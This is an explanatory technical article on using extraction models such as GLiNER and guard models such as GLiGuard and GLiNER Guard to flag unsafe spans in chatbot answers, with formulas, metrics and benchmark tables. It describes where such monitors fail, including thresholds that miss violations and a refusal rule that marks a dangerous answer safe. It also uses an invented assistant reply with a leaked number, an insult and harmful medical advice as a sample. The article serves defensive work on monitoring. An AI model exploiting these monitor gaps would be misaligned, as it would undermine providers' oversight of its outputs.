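# Flagging unsafe passages in language model outputs with extraction models

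## What it means to flag a span

Companies that offer chatbots usually place a second model, called a guard model, between the chatbot and its users, because even a carefully trained chatbot sometimes writes things that its provider forbids. The guard model checks prompts or outputs against a safety policy, which might rule out threats, instructions for building weapons or a stranger's home address. Most guard models classify an answer as a whole. An extraction model instead takes a text and a list of labels, which are the names or short descriptions of categories, and returns the passages that match each label. Each passage is a span, meaning a continuous stretch of text with a start and an end position. To flag a span is to claim that the answer breaks a rule and that the violation is in that passage.

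### One answer, three outputs

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chat assistant. A user writes that a parcel went to another customer by mistake, and also mentions a rash. The assistant replies:

> The other customer's number is 555-0142. He is an idiot. Stop taking your heart tablets until the rash clears.

The reply holds a customer's phone number, an insult, and medical advice from something that has no licence to give it. The simplest checker returns one verdict for the whole reply: flagged. A more detailed one returns a list of categories with scores, say personal data 0.97, insult 0.91, medical advice 0.62. An extraction model returns a list of spans (the scores here are invented):

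| Start | End | Text | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 39 | 555-0142 | phone number | 0.97 |
| 50 | 55 | idiot | insult | 0.91 |
| 57 | 110 | Stop taking your heart tablets until the rash clears. | medical advice | 0.62 |

Character positions start at zero, and the end is the position just after the last character. The five fields are the ones in *Advanced Usage*, the documentation for GLiNER, an open extraction model.

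The single verdict and the list of categories come from whole-text classification, in which a model assigns labels to the entire answer. OpenAI's free moderation service for developers works this way. It returns a true-or-false field named "flagged" and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, but doesn't show where in the text a problem occurs. The categories include harassment but not personal data or medical advice, so the service could at best detect the insult in the pharmacy's reply.

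Extraction labels spans of text within an answer. The labeled spans show which categories apply and where, information that a list of categories alone can't fully provide. This also adds a way to fail, because a model can pick the right category but mark the wrong words.

### Why a provider might want spans

A provider that knows which part of an answer is unsafe can remove that part and deliver the rest. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services, describes a checking service that offers this option. (PII is personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and card numbers.) The service's "Mask" action replaces only the detected item with its type, so the pharmacy's reply would begin "The other customer's number is {PHONE}". Its "Block" action withholds the entire answer and shows a message that the provider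 wrote beforehand. The provider can choose an action for each type of data and can set different actions for prompts and answers.

Masking has its own drawbacks. When OpenAI announced Privacy Filter, a 2026 model that masks personal data, it showed an email before and after masking. The model correctly masks the names, email address and phone number, but it also masks a product's launch date, which is hardly personal, and the email loses much of its point without it. Masking also suits some violations better than others. The pharmacy's reply is still useful without the phone number, but removing the medical sentence leaves the user with no answer about the rash.

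Spans also show a human reviewer the evidence. A reviewer who sees only the verdict "flagged" has to read the whole answer to find out why. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) studied spans in online comments for this reason in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*. Highlighting, they argued, helps moderators find the objectionable part sooner, especially in long posts, and makes it easier to approve or reject the system's decision. The gain is trivial when a reply is only three sentences long.

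Routing is a weaker reason to flag spans, because a list of categories is enough for a provider to send personal data to its privacy team and medical claims to a pharmacist. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model from Fastino Labs that sorts whole texts into 14 harm categories for routing and audit logging, without returning positions. Spans would also let the provider send the pharmacist the medical sentence without another customer's phone number.

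### Encoders, decoder guards and thresholds

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A decoder guard is a guard model that writes its verdict as text, one token at a time, as a chatbot does. An encoder reads the whole input at once and scores it without generating text. Zaratiana and colleagues also stress that a decoder interprets each token using only the text to its left, while an encoder uses the text on both sides.

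Reading from left to right is less of a problem for judging a finished answer than for marking spans, because a decoder guard reads the whole answer before it writes its verdict. Suppose the pharmacy's last sentence had continued with "is what my uncle heard from a neighbour, and it put him in hospital". The first words would no longer be advice, but a model that scores each token from left to right would have scored them before reading the correction. OpenAI built Privacy Filter by converting a model trained to generate text into one that labels every token in a single pass, using context from both directions. It marks spans, but only for eight fixed types of private information, so it is a span-level classifier that does not take its labels as input.

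The system flags a label or span when its score passes a threshold. The default in GLiNER is 0.5. According to its documentation, raising the threshold to 0.7 returns fewer spans, with a larger share of them correct, while lowering it to 0.3 returns more spans and more mistakes. At 0.7, the system would not flag the medical advice in the pharmacy's reply, because the advice scored 0.62.

The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary, though. Zaratiana and colleagues use it for every category and benchmark. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of tools that remove personal data, uses 0.01 for one extraction model, chosen for performance on a held-out part of the data. The meaning of a score therefore depends on the model, and a score of 0.62 is not a 62% chance of a violation. Anyone who deploys a model has to find a suitable threshold on their own texts.

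### Counting right and wrong flags

Take a checker that reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 break the policy:

| | Breaks the policy | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall, the share of violations that the checker flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable texts that the checker flags, is 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

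F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 73%. F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that flagged all 1,000 answers would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is 18%.

At a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, one flag in three is wrong when 100 of every 1,000 answers contain violations, and the share of wrong flags rises as violations get rarer. With 10 violations per 1,000 answers, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce 8 correct flags and 44 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. A vendor's F1 from a test set full of violations can therefore be a poor guide to performance on a service where nearly all answers are fine.

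The formulas for precision, recall and F1 also work for spans if one counts spans instead of answers. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, follows the usual strict convention that a span is correct only if it matches the reference exactly. It also gives a general form of the F1 formula, with a weight β that makes recall count for more when it is above 1. A pharmacy might want that if leaking a phone number is worse for it than masking text needlessly. The false-alarm rate is harder to adapt because it requires counting everything acceptable. The pharmacy's reply has 110 characters and therefore 6,105 possible stretches of text, nearly all of them acceptable. Counting false alarms per text avoids having to count these stretches.

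OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which detects personal data, scored well on a public benchmark, with 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall, for an F1 of 96%. About six of every hundred detections were wrong, and it missed about two of every hundred personal details. Some of these errors were due to mistakes in the benchmark's annotations, and F1 rose to 97.43% after OpenAI corrected them.

### Names and insults

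Span flagging descends from two lines of work. The older is named-entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and sorting them by type. *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, by Grishman and Sundheim, traces it to the Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy laboratory started in 1987 to encourage research on the automatic analysis of military messages. To attend, a research group had to submit a system for testing, and from early on the organisers scored its output against a hand-prepared answer key. The main measures, recall and precision, were worked out at the second conference, in 1989.

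By the fifth Message Understanding Conference, the tasks were so elaborate that most groups spent six months on them, and the organisers wanted a simpler task with immediate practical use. For the sixth, in 1995, they introduced the "named entity" task, which was to tag every person, organisation and place, as well as times, sums of money and percentages. The 2003 task of Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder sorted names into persons, organisations, locations and a remainder class for names such as "1000 Lakes Rally". For years a recogniser could find only the types in its training data. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by giving the model the types as input.

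Phone numbers fit this tradition well because they are short, they have clear boundaries, and people seldom disagree about whether something is a phone number. It is harder to decide whether a particular number is a violation, since the pharmacy's own number has the same form and breaks no rule.

The other line of work comes from the moderation of online comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had crowd workers highlight the words that made a comment toxic, in posts that averaged about 200 characters. The spans averaged between 8 and 13 characters, and most were single words, with "stupid" and "idiot" among the most frequent. The insult in the pharmacy's reply would be an easy case. But some toxic posts ended up with no toxic span. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021) point out one difficulty in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, which is that toxicity sometimes lies in a whole expression whose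 individual words are harmless.

### Why model outputs are different

The complication seen in comments is probably the normal case in language model output. The insult is the least realistic part of the pharmacy example, because developers train chatbots to be polite and a harmful answer usually has the same helpful tone as a harmless one. The medical sentence is more typical. It contains nothing that a word list would flag, and adding "Do not" to the front would turn it into sound advice.

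Model outputs also tend to be longer than the texts in earlier datasets. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier datasets of harmful spans, including the toxic comments and the hate-speech collection HateXplain, are a poor basis for training a checker of model outputs, partly because texts written by people are mostly under 200 words. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts, averaging about 416 words and 21 sentences each. A language model labeled 46% of those sentences harmful. The text to flag is therefore often about half of a long answer, spread over some ten sentences, whereas in a comment it was one word. Everyday traffic is probably milder, since part of FineHarm was produced with a model that lacks the usual safety training.

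Li and colleagues also tried to find the individual harmful words. They compared how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and under an uncensored version of it, and separately asked a strong language model to point the words out. They checked the results by hand and found neither method usable. They settled for labelling every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence, so in effect the sentence was the smallest unit they could judge.

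Developers of guard models have mostly kept the two kinds of task separate. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guard model, built on an extraction model, that handles both in one pass. However, it extracts only personal data as spans and classifies safety for the text as a whole. Of its 467,273 training examples, 108,702 have span labels, which cover 32 types such as passport, street and card number. Given the pharmacy's reply, the model could return 555-0142 with its position, but any safety label for the insult or the tablets would apply to all three sentences together.

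An extraction model accepts any label a user types, whether "phone number" or "medical advice", so the input format does not impose this division. Using a label for which the model had no training examples is called zero-shot use, and it makes these models attractive to a provider whose policy changes every few months. But the model may still mark the wrong sentences, or none. Can such a model mark unsafe passages of any kind, and at what precision?

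## How an extraction model matches spans to labels

GLiNER turns each label and every short stretch of the text into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length, then measures how well each label matches each stretch. Its successors keep this method but change other parts of the design.

### From words to vectors

The model takes the labels and the text as one sequence. A special marker comes before each label, and a separator divides the last label from the text. To check the pharmacy's reply for phone numbers and insults, the model would read a marker, "phone number", another marker, "insult", the separator, and then the reply.

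An encoder turns this sequence into one vector per token. It uses attention, which lets each token's vector draw on all the other tokens, so the vector for "555-0142" depends on both the surrounding words and the labels. GLiNER keeps the vector at each label's marker to represent that label, and one vector for each word of the text. If the encoder splits a word into several tokens, GLiNER keeps the first token's vector.

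The choice of encoder affects performance. The medium-sized GLiNER averaged an F1 of 55% on seven test sets with DeBERTa-v3, the encoder Zaratiana and colleagues used, and about 49% with the older BERT.

Two small networks then prepare the vectors for comparison. One refines each label's vector. The other builds a vector for each span from the vectors of its first and last words:

Sᵢⱼ = FFN(hᵢ ⊗ hⱼ)

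Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of the first and last words, ⊗ joins them end to end, and FFN is a feed-forward network with two layers. The words in between affect the span's vector only through attention. This probably works for a person's name, but for the pharmacy's medical advice, the model has to build the vector for the whole sentence from the vectors of "Stop" and "clears".

### Counting the candidates

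GLiNER doesn't pick out promising passages first. It scores every span up to a maximum width, which Zaratiana and colleagues set at 12 words. A text of N words has N spans of one word, N − 1 spans of two words, and so on, so with a maximum width of K the number of candidates is:

K × N − K × (K − 1) / 2

A 300-word answer has 3,600 − 66 = 3,534 candidate spans. With 14 labels, the number of harm categories in GLiGuard, the model computes 3,534 × 14 = 49,476 scores. Nearly all should be close to zero. If one in 10,000 wrongly passed the threshold, the answer would get about five false flags.

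Without a maximum width, the same answer would have 45,150 candidates, and the number would grow with the square of the text's length. Zaratiana and colleagues report that the limit did not harm recall, but they were looking for names. In FineHarm, the dataset of harmful chatbot answers, sentences average about 20 words, so a typical harmful sentence is too long to be a candidate. *GLiNER Multi-Task* (Stepanov and Shtopko, 2024) avoids the limit by scoring each word as the start, inside or end of a span.

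Candidate spans must also begin and end at word boundaries, as *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) notes of GLiNER2. If a chatbot reveals a username such as "anna5550142", the model can flag the whole username but not just the phone number inside it.

### Scoring three spans

The score for a span from word i to word j and a label t is:

φ(i, j, t) = σ(Sᵢⱼ · qₜ)

The vector qₜ is the refined vector of the label. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the dot product into a score between 0 and 1, and a dot product of zero becomes 0.5.

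GLiNER's vectors have 768 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that the label "phone number" has the vector (2, −1) and "insult" has (−1, 2). Three of the candidates in the pharmacy's reply might score as follows (all the vectors are invented):

| Span | Vector | Score for "phone number" | Score for "insult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 555-0142 | (1.5, −0.5) | σ(3.5) = 0.97 | σ(−2.5) = 0.08 |
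| number is 555-0142 | (0.2, −0.4) | σ(0.8) = 0.69 | σ(−1.0) = 0.27 |
| idiot | (−0.5, 0.9) | σ(−1.9) = 0.13 | σ(2.3) = 0.91 |

The 3.5 in the top row comes from 1.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1).

Each span passes the 0.5 threshold for one label, but two of the spans overlap. GLiNER resolves this with a greedy rule. It accepts the span with the highest score, discards every span that overlaps it, and repeats with the remaining spans. Here it keeps "555-0142", discards "number is 555-0142", and keeps "idiot".

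A second setting, for nested spans, allows one span to lie entirely inside another and rules out only partial overlaps. It would inconveniently keep all three spans here, but it seems the better choice for safety labels. If a threat includes someone's home address, the ordinary rule returns only the threat or the address, whichever scored higher, and the provider never learns about the other.

The formula scores each label separately, so the scores for a span don't have to add up to 1, and a span can pass for several labels or for none. There is some evidence that this reduces accuracy. *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an extraction model, CALON, in which all the labels compete with each other and with the option "none of these". CALON extracts a span if the labels' combined probability is high enough, then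 picks the most likely label. When this method was replaced with separate sigmoid scores, the average F1 on 15 test sets fell from 61.5% to 53.4%. Choosing a single label suits names better than violations, though, since one sentence can be both a threat and a disclosure of personal data.

### Training on 13,000 kinds of thing

Training adjusts the encoder and the small networks so that correct pairs of span and label score close to 1 and all other pairs close to 0. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is binary cross-entropy:

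L = −Σ [ y log φ + (1 − y) log(1 − φ) ]

The sum runs over every pair of span and label in a training example, with y equal to 1 for a correct pair and 0 for any other. If the pharmacy's reply were a training example, "555-0142" with its score of 0.97 would add only 0.03 to the loss. The span "number is 555-0142" would add 1.17 with its score of 0.69, because the loss treats a nearly correct span the same as any other wrong one.

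This loss is also why Zaratiana and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that the span has the given type. That interpretation is accurate only to the extent that the training data resemble the texts the model later processes.

ChatGPT labeled GLiNER's training data, a dataset called Pile-NER. The dataset's creators sampled 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and asked ChatGPT to extract all the entities in each passage and name their types. They gave it no list of types to choose from. After they removed bad outputs, 44,889 passages remained, with about 240,000 spans and 13,000 distinct types. GLiNER's flexibility depends on this variety, but the prompt asked for entities, so the dataset is a weak source of examples for a label like "medical advice".

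Pile-NER has another gap. It lists only types that are present in the passage, whereas most of the labels in a safety policy are absent from most answers. Zaratiana and colleagues filled the gap by adding types from other passages, for which the correct output was nothing. The share of these negative types had a large effect on precision:

| Share of negative types | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
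| 0% | 49.3% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
| 75% | 61.1% | 56.5% | 58.6% |

Of the three shares of negative labels (labels that match no span in the text) tried in training, 50% gave the best results on named entity recognition. A guard model might need a larger share because nearly all the outputs it reads are safe.

During training, Zaratiana and colleagues also limited each passage to 25 types, dropped some types at random and shuffled the order of the rest. Without shuffling, training can fail. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* describes fine-tuning GLiNER2, which means training it further on the researchers' own data. They did not shuffle the labels at first, and the model collapsed after a few hundred updates. With shuffling, longer training was stable.

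### Why a new label may not work

A conventional classifier's output layer has one set of learned weights for each category. Adding a category means adding a set of weights and collecting examples to train it. GLiNER replaces those weights with a vector that it computes from the words of the label. A user can therefore type a new label, such as "medical advice", and get scores for it without changing the model.

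Those scores may be poor for a new label, because nothing in the formula ensures that the label's vector points in the same direction as the vectors for the right spans. Training aligned the vectors for the labels in its data. How well they align for a new label depends partly on how similar it is to those labels.

In *Familiarity*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) tested this with the GLiNER design. They found that in some cases more than 80% of the labels in standard zero-shot tests were also in the training data, which inflates published zero-shot scores. They then filtered the training data by how similar its types were to the test labels. With one dataset, F1 was 42.5% after training on the most similar types and 23.7% after training on the least similar. With Pile-NER it fell from 43.5% to 29.8%, but training on moderately similar types gave an even lower score of 26.2%, so similarity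 doesn't fully explain the results.

A model's accuracy can also differ greatly between new labels in the same texts. *AAbAAC* (2026) presents a collection of 115 titles and abstracts about autoantibodies, antibodies that attack the body's own tissue. Without further training, the large GLiNER model reached an F1 of 60% for the label "Disease" and 7% for "Autoantibody location". Fine-tuning on four-fifths of the texts raised the location score to 60%. Human annotators agreed on locations almost as well as on the autoantibodies themselves, so the category was not especially vague. The label's wording may partly explain the low initial score, because the researchers tried few alternatives.

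A third label, "Autoantibody target", had a precision of 76% and a recall of 6%. A provider could easily mistake this kind of failure for success, because the model raises few false alarms while missing nearly all the spans it should find.

The problem also affects personal data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the large version of GLiNER2 had a zero-shot F1 of 67.7% on texts about music and 22.7% on scientific measurements. On three sets of personal data it averaged 50.2%, even with a short description of each type. These figures count only exact matches, so some of the failures are wrong boundaries. The scores are still far below the 96% that OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached on a different test with eight fixed types.

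### Encoding the labels separately

When a model reads the labels together with the text, the labels take up room in the input and must be processed again for every answer. Attention compares each token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the combined length. A 400-token answer with 50 tokens of labels takes 450², or about 200,000, comparisons. With 4,000 tokens of labels, the same answer takes over 19 million.

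In *The Million-Label NER*, Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues (2026) propose a bi-encoder, which has one encoder for the text and another for the labels. The model combines their vectors only through dot products, so a label's vector is the same for every text, and a provider can compute it once and cache it. The text encoder makes 160,000 comparisons for the 400-token answer however many labels there are. Only the number of dot products grows with the number of labels, and each one takes little compute.

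Minko and colleagues consider this attractive for guard models, whose policies may be long, differ between customers and change often. When a policy changes, the provider has to recompute only the labels that changed.

Stepanov and colleagues measured speed with 1 to 1,024 labels, running one text at a time on a powerful GPU. Their results for the small models, in texts per second, include:

| Model | 1 label | 16 labels | 128 labels | 1,024 labels |
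|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint encoder | 10.7 | 11.9 | 4.26 | 0.14 |
| Bi-encoder | 12.5 | 10.6 | 7.35 | 1.60 |
| Bi-encoder with cached labels | 14.7 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 14.3 |

The small bi-encoder with cached labels is about 100 times as fast as the small joint encoder at 1,024 labels, but only about 1.3 times as fast at 16 labels, which is close to the number in many safety policies. The 130-fold gain that Stepanov and colleagues report is for an even smaller bi-encoder. The measurements are rather noisy, since each is an average of ten runs. For example, the smallest bi-encoder, without caching, processed 27 texts per second with two labels, 5 with four and 22 with eight.

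The speed test stopped at 1,024 labels, fewer than the paper's title suggests, and did not measure how accuracy changed as the label set grew. Stepanov and colleagues tested accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, including seven datasets with 8 to 17 labels each. On these, the large bi-encoder averaged an F1 of 61.5%, against 60.9% for the large joint encoder. They conclude that separating the encoders loses little accuracy. But the models also used different text encoders, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the separation.

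Golde, Haller and Akbik (*What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, 2026) ran a better-controlled comparison, training both designs on the same data with each of five text encoders. The joint design averaged 48.4% and the bi-encoder 46.0%. The gap widened after longer training on 91 languages with the best text encoder: the joint design scored 48.9% and the bi-encoder 42.7%.

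They also extended a set of 15 labels to 1,000 by adding frequent types from Pile-NER, some of which were synonyms or finer versions of existing labels. F1 fell for both designs. It dropped sharply for the joint encoder beyond 250 labels, because the labels no longer fitted into one pass and scores from separate passes are not comparable. The bi-encoder is therefore the practical choice for very long lists, but caching does not stop similar labels from competing for the same spans.

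Switching designs also requires a new threshold. Golde and colleagues found that the bi-encoder gave correct spans an average score of 0.38, with 40.5% scoring above 0.5. The joint encoder gave them an average of 0.57, with 62.1% above 0.5. The bi-encoder did best with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3, and the joint encoder with one between 0.4 and 0.5. A provider who switched to a bi-encoder but kept a threshold of 0.5 would miss most of the correct spans.

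The difference may arise because a joint encoder can adjust a label's vector to the text, whereas a bi-encoder has to use the same vector for "medical advice" in every conversation. Stepanov and colleagues argue that the names of entity types seldom need such adjustment. They concede that joint encoding may have an advantage where a span's type depends heavily on its surroundings, and give the dataset HarveyNER as an example. Their bi-encoders scored at most 15.0% on it, while the joint encoders scored between 17.4% and 19.1%. Safety labels seem closer to this hard case, since the right label for a phone number can depend on whether it belongs to the pharmacy or a customer.

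### What GLiNER2 adds

GLiNER can only extract spans, so a provider that also wanted to classify the whole answer needed a second model. *GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) combines span extraction, structured extraction and text classification in one encoder with 205 million parameters. The user describes the tasks in a schema, and the model performs them all in one pass. Labels can come with short descriptions, and the input can be up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with 512 for GLiNER.

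The schema goes before the text, as GLiNER's labels do. Each task begins with a marker and a name, followed by items that each have a marker. Entity types, structure fields and classification labels use different markers. The model then extracts spans as before, by computing a vector for each span, taking dot products and applying a sigmoid.

Structured extraction groups spans that belong together. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes "Mrs Hill is on 555-0142 and our branch is on 555-0100", and the schema defines a structure called "contact" with the fields "owner" and "number". A small network first uses the vector at the structure's marker to predict how many contacts the text contains, from 0 to 19. If it predicts two, the model makes two versions of each field's vector and matches each version to spans as usual. Ideally it returns Mrs Hill with 555-0142 and the branch with 555-0100.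 The provider could then mask the customer's number and leave the pharmacy's own, which it could not do from a plain list of phone numbers. Zaratiana and colleagues found no established zero-shot benchmark for this task and did not evaluate it, so it is unclear how well it works in practice.

GLiNER2 was trained on 254,334 examples, about half of them real documents and half synthetic texts such as emails and bank records, with annotations by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doing several tasks made it slightly less accurate at finding names, with an average F1 of 59.0% on five specialised test sets, against 61.5% for the medium-sized GLiNER. It is fast enough to run without a GPU, and classifying a text took 130 milliseconds with 5 labels and 208 with 50.

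Classification uses a simpler formula than span extraction:

logitₜ = MLP(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the vector at the label's marker, and MLP is another small network that turns this vector into a single number. If several labels can apply at once, a sigmoid converts each number into a score. If only one can apply, softmax converts the numbers into scores that add up to 1. GLiNER2, without training on the tasks, averaged 72% accuracy on seven test sets of topics, sentiments and customer requests, while GPT-4o averaged 84%. None of these test sets was about safety.

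The classification formula doesn't include a span. Attention has already mixed information from the whole answer into the label's vector, so the model can score "medical advice" without comparing that label to any particular sentence. Like the safety verdicts of GLiNER Guard and GLiGuard, the score doesn't identify where in the text the label applies.

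## Guard models built on extraction models

Most of the guard models that developers built on GLiNER's design in 2026 use its flexible labels to classify texts. HiveTrace, which makes monitoring tools for chatbots, based GLiNER Guard on GLiNER2. Fastino Labs did the same with GLiGuard, a separate model despite the similar name, and later combined it with a detector of personal data. Opir, from the companies Knowledgator and Wordcab, uses GLiClass, a relative of GLiNER made for classification. All four models take the labels as input and score them with an encoder, but they return spans only for personal data and similar entities:

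| Model | Returned as spans | Returned as labels on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | 32 types of entity | safety, 30 harm labels, 15 attack labels, 13 intents, 10 tones |
| GLiGuard | nothing | safety, refusal, 14 harm categories, 11 attack strategies |
| Opir | nothing | safety, toxicity, attacks, any other categories the user lists |
| Fastino's combined model | 42 types of personal data | the same tasks as GLiGuard |

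### A threat without a position

In an example from the GLiNER Guard documentation by Minko and colleagues, the input is a message that demands $500 for John Smith, gives Smith's email address, and threatens to leak the reader's photos if the money isn't sent. The model extracts the name and email address and labels the whole message "unsafe", but it doesn't locate the blackmail that makes the message unsafe.

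A user could add "threat" to the list of span labels. Minko and colleagues write that labels outside their list may work, but they have not benchmarked them. Little in the training data suggests that "threat" would work well. Fewer than a quarter of the examples have span labels, which they attribute to a shortage of well-labeled personal data. The most common types are persons (52,754 spans), companies (36,365), event dates (31,335) and email addresses (31,024). Some of the 32 types, such as landmarks and products, are hardly personal, but none is a harm such as a threat or a dangerous instruction. Training also limited spans to 12 words for the two compact versions of the model and 8 for the larger one, Omni.

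Even for personal data, HiveTrace's own pipeline combines the model with fixed rules. The model finds names and addresses, and the rules detect phone numbers, card numbers and other items with a regular format.

The whole-text labels are much broader and include fraud, grooming, self-harm and weapons. An answer can have several at once. One of the 30 harm labels is "none", and a few others, such as "war", "political" and "religious", are topics rather than harms. A harmless answer about the causes of the First World War could correctly receive the label "war", so a provider can't treat every label as a violation.

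### How GLiGuard scores a label

GLiGuard has no span task, and its classification path can't locate a passage. Its input is laid out like GLiNER2's, with a marker called P before each task's name and a marker called L before each label. For the pharmacy's reply, the model might read P, "response safety", L, "safe", L, "unsafe", then another P, the name of the harm task, and its 15 labels (the 14 categories and "benign"), each after an L. A separator and the reply follow.

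The encoder, DeBERTa-v3, computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token. GLiGuard keeps only the vectors at the L markers, which already reflect the whole reply through attention. As in GLiNER2, a small network turns each of them into one number:

sₜ = w₂ · ReLU(W₁hₜ + b₁) + b₂

Here hₜ is the vector at the marker for label t. The matrix W₁ expands it to 1,536 numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and w₂ combines the rest into a single raw score. The same layer sizes appear in DanKau's *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, a conversion of GLiGuard for other software. The scoring network has about 1.2 million weights and is the same for every label of every task, so labels get different scores only because their vectors differ.

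Softmax then gives the final scores for the safety task, where only one label can apply, and a sigmoid gives them for the harm categories. With invented raw scores, the result for the pharmacy's reply might be:

| Task | Label | Raw score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response safety (softmax) | unsafe | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| | safe | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Harm category (sigmoid) | PII exposure | 3.5 | 0.97 |
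| | regulated advice | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| | benign | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| | violence and weapons | −3.0 | 0.05 |

The same raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.18 under softmax, which normalises it against a higher score, and 0.62 under the sigmoid. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would return "unsafe", "PII exposure" and "regulated advice", which covers unauthorised medical advice.

If no harm category reaches the threshold, GLiGuard returns the one with the highest score. An answer that scored 0.45 for "regulated advice" and 0.40 for "benign" would still get the label "regulated advice". Zaratiana and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if either the safety task or the harm task indicates a problem, so this answer would be flagged even though its harm score is below the threshold.

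A predicted refusal instead makes the verdict "safe". This is sensible for an answer that only declines a request. But suppose the pharmacy's assistant had written that it couldn't give medical advice, and then told the customer to stop the tablets anyway. If GLiGuard labeled the answer a refusal, the rule would mark the whole answer "safe", including the dangerous sentence.

Span scoring uses the vectors of the reply's own words, which GLiGuard discards. The reply has 19 words, so a maximum span width of 12 words gives 162 candidate spans. An extraction model with the same 15 labels would compute 162 × 15 = 2,430 scores, each for a span with a particular start and end. GLiGuard computes only 15 scores, none of which is tied to a particular place in the text.

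DanKau's conversion also includes a span module that GLiGuard inherited from GLiNER2. In principle someone could use it, but its spans are probably worse than those of the original GLiNER2, because GLiGuard's training changed the encoder that supplies the module's input and included no span examples.

### One harm per training example

GLiGuard's training labels also describe whole texts. Most come from WildGuardTrain, a dataset with human labels for whether the prompt is safe, whether the answer is safe, and whether the answer is a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to assign one of the 14 harm categories to each unsafe example. GLiGuard can return several categories, but it learned from examples with only one. Unlike those examples, the pharmacy's reply fits more than one category, because it contains both a leaked number and medical advice.

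For the harm categories, the loss is GLiNER's binary cross-entropy, summed over labels instead of span-label pairs. For the safety task, the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's score. If "unsafe" is correct and scores 0.82, the loss is 0.20.

Zaratiana and colleagues found in early experiments that the model was overconfident, so they added an entropy term. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

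H(p) = −Σ p log p

An entropy term typically subtracts a small multiple of the scores' entropy from the loss, which discourages extreme scores during training. For example, scores of 0.82 and 0.18 have an entropy of 0.47, while 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. Zaratiana and colleagues give neither the formula nor the weight of their entropy term, and they don't report results without it, so it is hard to tell how much it helped.

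### How Opir pools a text

Opir does build a vector for the text, unlike GLiGuard. As Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, explain, GLiClass encodes the labels and the text together and then pools the results, meaning that it reduces many token vectors to one. It can do this in several ways. In training Opir, they averaged the token vectors to represent the text and used the first token's vector to represent each label:

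z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

aₜ = g(z, qₜ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the token vectors, qₜ is the label's vector, and g is a scorer that compares the two. It may be a dot product or a small network, depending on the model version. A softmax or sigmoid follows, as in GLiGuard.

Averaging the token vectors could dilute a short violation. In a 400-token answer, a harmful sentence of 20 tokens supplies only 5% of the vectors. Attention reduces this problem because the other tokens' vectors also contain information about that sentence.

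If the scorer is a dot product, the label's score equals the average of the dot products for each token. A developer could then calculate how much each word contributed, and perhaps highlight the largest contributions. But training optimizes only the average, and attention can transfer evidence of a harm to harmless words. The usage code in Knowledgator's *Opir* repository returns a label and a score, but no positions.

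The training data came mostly from language models. A language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each category in a detailed taxonomy. Stepanov and Smechov then fine-tuned another model to answer them and had language models judge whether each answer was safe. They added harmless texts on sensitive subjects and parts of two public datasets, WildGuard and Aegis 2.0. The English version has 426,356 examples.

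### Accuracy on chatbot answers

GLiNER Guard is considerably weaker than the best decoder guards on answers. Minko and colleagues measured F1 for the unsafe class on two sets of model responses, Aegis 2.0 and PolyGuard, the second of which covers 17 languages:

| Model | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 responses | PolyGuard responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2, without safety training | 209 million | 75.7% | 29.9% |
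| GLiNER Guard, joint encoder | 147 million | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 145 million | 74.4% | 49.9% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 74.6% | 58.9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, a decoder guard | 8 billion | 80.4% | 79.2% |

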